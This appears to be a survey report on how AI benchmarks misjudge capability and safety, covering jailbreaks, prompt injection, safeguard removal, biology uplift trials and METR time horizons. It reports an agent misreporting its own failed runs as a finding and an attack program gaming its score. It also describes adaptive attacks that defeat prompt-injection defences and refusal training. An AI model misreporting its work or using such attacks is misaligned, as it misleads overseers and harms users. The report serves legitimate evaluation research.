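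Many published scores don't come with enough information to judge whether the budget was adequate. The June team checked 61 sources that reported results on its seven benchmarks, including developers' announcements, leaderboards and papers. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 28 didn't specify how many answers the model could submit. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest budget at which a model stops solving new tasks. It also wants to predict the results of high-budget runs from low-budget ones, but such forecasts assume that the curve relating score to budget keeps its shape beyond the budgets tested.

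### Old models and missing settings in published research

Many academic studies also underestimate what AI can do, because they test models that are already out of date. In *Frontier Lag* (posted May 2026, revised September 2026), Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated a language model in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning or another applied field. For 12,668 of these, they could use the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the model with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

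The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points. The evidence that papers test outdated models is solid, but the size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The gap may be smaller there because researchers who record their dates take more care to test recent models, or because the estimated dates for other papers are too late, which would make those papers' models look more outdated than they were.

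Papers omit model settings almost as often as dates. Among papers on reasoning models whose full text was available, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on. By the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not learn that the study used a small, cheap model with no tools.

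Gringras and Salahshoor multiply the effects of such weaknesses to illustrate how they might compound. If a weaker scaffold leaves 53% of the performance, missing tools leave 69%, and the other weaknesses reduce it further, a study might see only about 12% of what the best system could do. They acknowledge that the factors aren't independent and that some mix a change of setting with a change of model. The 53%, for example, comes partly from replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR changed only the scaffold and found no clear difference, so the 12% is better read as a warning that weaknesses can compound than as an estimate of their combined effect.

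Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the studies with a newer model or a better set-up. Doing so would probably make some of the reported failures disappear, but the audit doesn't show which ones.

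## How many safety failures fixed attack sets miss

A safety test can miss failures that a better attacker would find, just as a capability test can miss abilities that a model would show with a larger budget. Many safety tests use a fixed set of known attacks. For example, *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a new safety index that combines four public benchmarks with a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. A model that scores well on such a test resists the techniques it includes, but researchers have to try other attacks to find out whether the model resists those too.

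### Why a fixed set of attacks ages

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 published jailbreaks, all of which work on a model, and attackers could invent 1,000 others that also work. The developer trains the model on the 100 until none of them works, which also blocks 200 of the 1,000. The attack success rate on the benchmark has fallen from 100% to zero, but attackers could still invent 800 jailbreaks that work. The benchmark can't measure how well the training carries over to new attacks, because it contains only attacks the model was trained on.

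Public lists also leave out many attacks that developers know about. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get models to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that participants are not allowed to publish what they find. Anthropic's terms forbid publishing even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it consents.

Old attacks are still good at revealing when developers have neglected to defend a model against known jailbreaks. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested.

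Gray Swan, like MLCommons, keeps its test items private so that they become outdated more slowly, and it collects new attacks from public contests. On its test for help with biological weapons, a single attempt succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026.

An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker revises in response to the particular defence. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed prompts with adaptive ones on four models. Each of three programs repeatedly rewrote the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) to make the answers more harmful. GPT-5.1 graded the danger of each answer from 0 to 1. With the most effective program, the average score rose from 0.09 to 0.79 for Qwen 3 8B and from 0.05 to 0.35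 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose only from 0.65 to 0.77. Qwen had looked far safer than Gemini on the fixed prompts, but after the rewriting the two were about equally dangerous. Errors like this make fixed attacks unreliable for ranking models as well as for scoring them.

The experiment was small, and GPT-5.1 both guided the rewriting and graded the results, so the programs may partly have learned what GPT-5.1 grades as dangerous. Shamsi and colleagues checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with its grades. Most chatbot users also can't change the system prompt, although developers who build products on a model usually can.

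### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, ran a much larger comparison in October 2025, covering 12 published defences. They tested two against jailbreaks and the other ten against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file so that an AI agent reading it will work for the attacker instead of the user.

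Three of the defences add to or mark up the prompt, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Four use a separate filter to flag suspicious text. The last two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know, such as a secret key that the model should be able to repeat if nobody has tampered with its input.

All the attacks followed the same cycle. The attacker proposed a text, saw how the defended system responded, scored the result and used it to write the next attempt. In some experiments, the attacker was a language model that the team trained further during the attack. In others, a search program kept a pool of promising attempts and had a language model vary them. More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

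Designers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the 12 defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed attack to 96% with the search program. Against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks, the trained attacker succeeded on every request.

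The search program also succeeded more often when the team gave it information about how a defence works. The defence MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search program got past MELON 76% of the time without this information and 95% of the time with it.

The next table shows the success rates, in percent, of a fixed attack and the search program against two models on prompt-injection tasks. The search program could query the system up to 800 times per task.

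| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| MELON (second run) | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

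The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. A tester who used only that attack would have given every set-up a perfect score and couldn't have told whether any defence helped. The search results show that Spotlighting and PIGuard did help, reducing the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to just under 50%.

PIGuard's protection came at a high price, though. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of users' ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

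The fixed attack in the table is a single template from AgentDojo, the benchmark that supplied the tasks. A larger fixed set would probably have found more failures, but GPT-5 Mini's results show how wide the gap can be. The team checked every successful attack by hand. The check was needed because one attacking program had learned to raise its score without testing the defence, by repeating a phrase many times.

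### Search programs and human attackers

The search program and the human contestants attacked the same 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. The fixed attack succeeded in none of them and the search program in 69%, while in every scenario at least one contestant succeeded.

The 100% combines many people's results, and no single attacker achieved it. If 200 people each have an independent 3% chance of breaking a system, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^200, or 99.8%. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search program, and the other two did worse than the program. The program also had just one run per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think it would have done better with several.

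The combined figure is still the relevant one for a company with a public product. The company has to withstand everyone who tries, and one person's success is enough if they share the method. The 75% is closer to what a lone criminal could do, though it may be too high because it came from the best of the three.

Most human attempts failed. Against GPT-5, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded in any of the contest's published results, with or without a defence. These rates are hard to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried.

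The experiment has other limits. Most of the defences came from research papers, though Google sells one of them, Model Armor. All 29 shared scenarios involved prompt injection, so the comparison between people and programs doesn't directly measure how easily either could get weapons advice from a chatbot.

Nasr and colleagues also left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an attack on such an agent was bound to fail, because hidden instructions couldn't change the plan. These designs suit only some tasks, but they are an important exception to the bleak results, which concern defences that rely on a model or filter to recognise an attack.

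### Automated attacks on Claude models

The companies that sell leading models spend far more on safeguards than most researchers can. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (June 2026), Franco ran automated attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. A later revision added Fable 5.1.

Franco used 7,826 harmful requests and four kinds of attack. The simplest applied six fixed disguises, such as an encoding or a role-play, to every request. In the persuasion attack, a second model reworded each request once, without access to the target's response. The other two attacks revised their prompts after each response, and one of them, tree search, explored several versions at once. Five models from different companies then graded the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four rated harmful.

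| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Persuasion, one rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated revision (part of the requests only) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row slightly understates the fixed attacks relative to the other rows, because each request counts as six attempts there, one per disguise, but as one attempt under tree search. The disguises worked on at most 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5, even if every success was on a different request. Tree search still succeeded on at least 8 times as many requests for Opus 4.8 and 23 times as many for Fable 5. About half of its successes against the two Fable models came in the first of three rounds.

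Fable 5 resisted tree search better than Opus 4.8 largely because it often didn't reply. Across the persuasion and tree-search attacks, it returned text in 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among tree-search attempts that got a reply, 9.7% succeeded against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8, so Franco concludes that the two models resist adaptive search about equally well when they reply. However, an attacker who gets no reply has also failed, so the rates in the table better reflect how often an attacker would succeed.

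The newest model, Fable 5.1, was the easiest to persuade. The persuasion attack succeeded about 18 times as often against it as against Fable 5, although the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell by nearly half. Part of the change may be due to the newer attacking model Franco used against Fable 5.1. Even so, a developer can't assume that a safety result for one version holds for the next.

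The rates depend heavily on how many graders must agree. Across persuasion and tree search combined, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 5.8% when four of the five graders had to agree and 1.4% when all five did. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule. People checked only small samples of the answers. The requests ranged from malware to trademark misuse, so the average rate is a poor measure of catastrophic risk.

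These results are consistent with FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 in July 2026. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI needed one method that worked on most requests, while Franco's programs could use a different prompt for each request. A model can withstand the first kind of attack and still fail against the second about one time in twenty.

### Universal jailbreaks and expert effort

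A *universal jailbreak* is an attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests to the same model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AI Security Institute researcher, treats these jailbreaks as a separate problem from one-off failures because a harmful project usually takes many exchanges with a model. Someone who needs answers to 20 questions will get about one from an attack that works on 5% of requests, and about 18 from an attack that works on 90%.

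By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Once jailbroken, the systems answered nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards. Yes-or-no results would have shown the same failure for every system, but the institute also recorded how long its experts took to find each jailbreak.

In tests of two leading systems released six months apart, the experts needed 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to break the second's.

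The ratio is very uncertain because there was only one search per system. If experts find working jailbreaks at random, at a constant average rate for each system, then search times of 10 minutes and 7 hours are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to about 1,600. The methods the experts needed are better evidence of improvement than the ratio. They broke the first system with a publicly known weakness, but had to invent a new jailbreak for the second.

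Some safeguards improved much more than others, and they were strong where companies had put work into them. Davies gives an example in which experts needed 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content. The institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and how well it resisted attack, with ability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

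Researchers have continued to find universal jailbreaks in 2026. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's experts found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report another that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, even though FAR.AI's automated search had found none for that model.

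In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, success rates ranged from 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These were individual breaks, not necessarily universal jailbreaks. But if the contest's 5.7 million messages were spread evenly over its 26 models, even the 0.3% rate would mean more than 600 successful attacks on GPT-6.1 Terra.

### When anyone can download the model

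Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the developer's filters and account checks no longer protect the model. Users can also train it to stop refusing, and the developer can't fix a jailbreak in copies that people already have.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured how dangerous models from two downloadable families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, were before and after their safeguards were removed. One removal method fine-tuned the model on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Another altered the weights to suppress the internal activity associated with refusing, which required no training.

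A direct test would use real questions about weapons together with correct answers, which would be dangerous to publish. The team therefore estimated a model's *effective dangerous capability* as

share of harmful requests answered × share of WMDP questions answered correctly.

Most questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark that includes WMDP-Cyber, are harmless in themselves. The *safety gap* is the estimate without safeguards minus the estimate with them.

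In the biology tests on Llama 3, most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while models without safeguards answered up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed their knowledge scores. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, answered about 55% of the WMDP questions correctly, and the largest, with 405 billion, about 85%. Suppose both would answer 5% of harmful requests with safeguards and 95% without. The estimate, which is the response rate times accuracy, would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 for the small model, a gap of about 0.5, and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the large one, a gap of about 0.77.

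The gap grew with model size in both families. With safeguards in place, the estimate stayed below 0.05 for most of the Llama models, whatever their size. Someone who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no increase in danger, even though the largest models would be much more useful to anyone who removed the safeguards.

The measure has some weaknesses. A model that knew nothing and picked answers at random would get about 25% of the WMDP questions right, so it would score 0.24 if it complied with 95% of harmful requests. Multiplying the two shares also assumes that a model is as good at dangerous questions as at harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the danger. Fine-tuning made answers to ordinary trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though the method without training had little effect on their quality. The models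 are also old now, and their safeguards are fairly simple.

Those weaknesses affect the size of the gap more than its existence. Davies reports that the institute found downloadable models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A developer could instead try to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this was effective for downloadable models of proteins, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning. Testing a downloadable model after fine-tuning is therefore more informative than counting its refusals.

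### People, programs and the cost of an attack

Human experts are still most useful for finding new kinds of attack. They can also combine weaknesses that a test of the model alone would miss. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two new flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined ordinary software attacks with hijacking of the agent. This worked about half the time, and under certain conditions it let an attacker control the agent's session remotely and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

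Experts with inside access can test each layer of protection separately. The British and American institutes did this with the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Burges Salmon reports that Anthropic changed the design of its safeguards in response. A public benchmark score would have done little to help Anthropic find which layer had failed.

Programs now do much of the remaining work of finding attacks. They can try to jailbreak a model on thousands of requests and repeat the same search on every new version. In February 2026 AISI introduced a technique, invented by people but run by a program, that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This had previously taken its experts hours of work.

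Measuring the effort needed to break a safeguard reveals differences between systems that a pass rate misses. For example, two models could both block every attack on a list, even though experts can break one in 10 minutes and need 7 hours to break the other. Developers can also use this measure to judge whether a safeguard will stop the attackers they are worried about. A safeguard that takes a specialist a working day to break will stop most casual users.

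Testers have to state who made the effort and with what tools. The AI Security Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts, while a new automated attack could cut the time for everyone.

A universal jailbreak can also cost little per harmful answer. At $200 an hour, 7 hours of expert work costs $1,400, or $1.40 per answer if the jailbreak is used to get 1,000 harmful answers. Anyone who copies it from a website pays nothing to find it. How quickly the developer notices and fixes a jailbreak can therefore matter as much as how long it took to find.

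Effort also doesn't measure how much harm an attack allows. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a November 2026 proposal from the Frontier Model Forum to grade jailbreaks somewhat as security researchers grade software flaws. The grade would consider what ability the attacker gains, how wide a range of requests the jailbreak works on, and how easy it is to use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers currently grade reported jailbreaks themselves by rules they often don't publish, so a jailbreak in one company's most serious category may barely concern another company.

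## Whether high scores carry over to people and real work

A jailbreak or a high capability score matters only if someone can use what the model produces. Most benchmarks test the model without a user, while uplift studies test how much it helps people. In February 2026, two teams published uplift studies of biology novices using models from mid-2025. Their results seem contradictory at first.

### Novices in a laboratory

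AI models did very well on written biology tests in 2025. On one benchmark of practical virology problems, the best reasoning model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a randomised trial to find out whether such knowledge would help beginners with physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial.

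The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no teacher. Of these, 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The team had the models' safety filters switched off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain a weak result.

Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. The main measure, which the team chose before the trial, was the share of people who completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have done anything from cutting the completion rate by three quarters to more than doubling it.

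With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than half the time.

A long sequence of tasks can also hide a benefit at one stage. Suppose novices independently have a 60% chance of passing the first task, 50% of passing the second and 20% of passing the third, so about 6% complete all three. If AI raises the first chance to 75% and doesn't change the others, the completion rate rises only to 7.5%, or about one extra person in a group of 77.

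The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in cell culture (growing cells), where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, this difference was larger, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. But excluding people after random assignment weakens the comparison, because the regular attenders in the AI group may differ from those in the other group.

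Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Still, the result makes a very large effect on such tasks unlikely, at least for similar novices using those models.

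People with AI also got further before they stopped. The team split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. These 21 results overlap as evidence, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Under a statistical model that allows for this, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. With more than eight weeks, people might turn that head start into more completed work, but the trial didn't test this.

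### Novices at a computer

The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), involved no laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, most of them from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave novices questions and computer tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions over two months, switching between using AI and working without it. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with AI or without. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

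Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were on average 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also describe a roughly fourfold gain as the largest on any one benchmark. An average can't exceed the largest value, so the 4.16 may be a ratio of odds instead of accuracies. In that case, a novice who would get 20% of questions right without AI would get about 51% right with it, which is still a large improvement.

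Four of the benchmarks had results from human experts, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The comparison therefore shows that AI can make up for a lot of missing training on written problems, but it doesn't show whether training still matters when everyone has AI.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. To see how this can happen, suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. A novice accepts its answer 70% of the time, without being able to tell when it is right, and otherwise relies on their own answer, which is right 15% of the time. The novice will score

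0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15% = 46.5%.

With the model's help, the novice scores three times what they would alone, but still 13.5 points below the model itself. So even in the study that found a large benefit, the benchmark score overstated how well novices did with the models' help.

Safeguards did little to hold the novices back. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be misused.

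### Why the two results differ

The 95% intervals from the two studies do not quite overlap, since one ends at 2.62 and the other begins at 2.63. But the studies estimate different outcomes, so both estimates could be right.

In the computer study, a novice who copied a correct answer from a model got full credit for it. In the laboratory, even with a perfect answer, a novice still had to carry out the work by hand, notice when something had gone wrong and describe the problem to the model. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded images. Yet participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. That makes sense if they mainly needed to see how a skilled person does something, which is hard to learn from text.

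Hong and colleagues also found that participants could get usable step-by-step help with cell culture, but that models often made mistakes on the cloning task, which required analysing DNA sequences. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. A benchmark that tests each kind of knowledge separately can hide this problem, because a high average score doesn't help someone whose project depends on the part the model gets wrong.

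Poor prompting is a plausible third explanation. The computer study supports it, because the models did better without the novices. The laboratory evidence is mixed. Every participant had four hours of training in using AI, and neither earlier experience with AI nor heavier use clearly predicted success with cell culture. But these comparisons were small, and the number of words exchanged with a model is a poor measure of skill.

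Over the eight weeks, people with AI lowered their estimates of how much it had helped them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. A survey of either group would have been a poor substitute for the trial.

The two studies suggest that mid-2025 models made written biology problems much easier for novices but helped rather little with physical laboratory work. The laboratory trial tested beginners working alone. A trained biologist who lacks one piece of knowledge could gain much more, because that person already has the manual skills.

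### A comparison between two 2026 models

Newer models might help people considerably more, but the biology studies can't show how much more. METR tried a quick way to measure this kind of change in AI research. Its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published November 30, 2026), randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model.

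People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Everyone did the same task, so easier tasks can't explain the difference. Since nobody had to work without AI, METR could run the experiment with people who now rely on it.

This design measures only the difference between two models. Fable 5 users could be 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 users whether Opus 4.6 makes researchers three times as fast or doesn't help at all. The participants also did just one task, and a program can easily measure how fast a script runs. A researcher who has to decide which experiment is worth running may gain much less.

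A speed-up calculated this way can also make a small difference in quality look large. Suppose that people with Opus 4.6 had cut the script's running time by 50% after 4.4 hours and by 52% after eight. A group that reached 52% in 4.4 hours would then count as 1.8 times as fast, despite being only 2 percentage points ahead at that time. If progress had been steady, the same 1.8 would mean a much bigger lead.

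### Longer tasks and weaker judgment

METR's time horizons also depend on people, because the length of each task is the time people take to complete it. By early 2026, models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. METR (2026) noted in a progress report for February that most of the tasks behind the original figures had taken human contractors eight hours or less. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

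Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore added longer tasks and more open-ended ones in METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Models did much worse where success depended on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider a single one useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are limited evidence about judgment in general, and the first result would be more informative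 if we knew how many human-designed evaluations the same staff would reject. But both results fit Kapoor and colleagues' complaint that benchmarks favour work a program can check.

Weak judgment can limit the benefit of AI even when it does the rest of a job very quickly. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of k and leaves the rest as it was, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

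1 / (1 − p + p/k).

With p = 0.6 and k = 10, the job gets done about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would be only 2.5 times as fast. This is one way to reconcile 27-hour time horizons with a Newsroom America report that month, which said a heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

The human completion times used to calculate a time horizon can be too long or too short. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR times know little about a project beforehand, much like a new hire or a freelancer. If an employee who knows the code could do a freelancer's 27-hour task in nine hours, a model with a 27-hour horizon in the freelancer's time has a nine-hour horizon in the employee's.

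METR's standard method also averages only the successful human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that counting the failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, so a horizon of 10 hours would become roughly 13 to 15. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so we can be more confident about how fast horizons are growing than about how long they are.

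Equal growth in time horizons does not always reflect equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models from their results on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with length. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

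A horizon is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who gave it one such task repeatedly would usually see it succeed much more or much less than half the time.

### Code that passes its tests

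Software benchmarks usually count code as correct if it passes automated tests. A maintainer, the person responsible for a software project, also has to consider whether the code is easy to understand, is documented, and solves the problem in a way that won't cause trouble later. AI agents' performance dropped substantially when METR had their work judged as a whole instead of by a program. METR had earlier found that agents also did worse on messier tasks.

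A fairly modest rejection rate can shorten a time horizon a lot. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In its simplest form, the chance of passing the tests on a task of length t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + t/h),

where h is the 50% time horizon. If maintainers accept a share a of the code that passes, the chance of getting accepted code is a × P(t), which equals 50% when

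t = (2a − 1) × h.

A model with a 10-hour horizon on automated tests would have a 6-hour horizon for accepted code if maintainers accepted 80% of the code that passed, and a 2-hour horizon if they accepted 60%. If they accepted half, the model would not produce acceptable code more than half the time on any task, however short. The model's real success rate may fall more steeply with task length, which would make the loss smaller, but maintainers probably reject more of the longer work, which would make it larger.

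However, acceptance can be too strict a standard. A maintainer who rejects code over its style may need only ten minutes to fix it, in which case the model has still saved most of the work. Counting only accepted code therefore understates how much a model helps someone willing to fix its output, even though test scores without maintainer review overstate how much it can do unsupervised.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the difference between benchmarks and real work is enormous. Naam compared time horizons predicted from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

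Some of that difference comes from the comparison itself. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, which adds error, and the companies may measure task length differently from METR. Employees also know their projects, so they may work faster than METR's contractors. If they are three times as fast, and the human times are off by a further factor of 2.3, together these would explain a factor of about 7. Benchmark-based horizons would still be almost five times too long, so Naam is probably right that they are exaggerated, but the factor of 33 shouldn't be treated as a measurement of how much.

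### AI on Epoch AI's own tasks

Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work to do. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the October round tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees.

The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is still failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models may also be less than two thirds of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier requirements first.

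In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that human testers also make. It had to run a small experiment on other models, and it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a cluttered, hard-to-read chart.

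The test can also make models look slightly worse than they are. Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If the test had kept it as a twelfth task with a score of 100%, the average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. Any test that drops tasks once models master them will understate progress.

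Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by humans. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre, so whether a model was good enough depended partly on whether it would replace an employee or a contractor.

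The 17-point difference is a problem for the view that benchmarks can at least rank models, because the same two models are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But with only about a dozen tasks, one or two unusual results can move an average substantially. In a set of 11, a 66-point difference on one task changes the difference between the two models' averages by 6 points. The models might also rank differently on work outside Epoch AI, such as a hospital's.

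### The limits of uplift studies

Human studies can raise or lower the estimate of a model's ability drawn from a benchmark. The laboratory trial is a reason to expect less from a high virology score, while the failed human attempts in METR's data are a reason to raise METR's time horizons. But each correction applies only to the people, tasks and models tested, and human studies also have serious weaknesses.

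Most of these studies are small. Some earlier uplift studies in biology had only 8 to 10 participants, and ten people answered all the written questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Even the laboratory trial, with 153 people, was too small to reliably detect differences in an outcome that only about 6% achieved. It would have needed roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

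A larger trial would be expensive. If all 153 participants had attended all 39 four-hour sessions, they would have spent almost 24,000 hours in the laboratory. At $20 an hour, that comes to about $477,000, not counting staff, equipment and materials.

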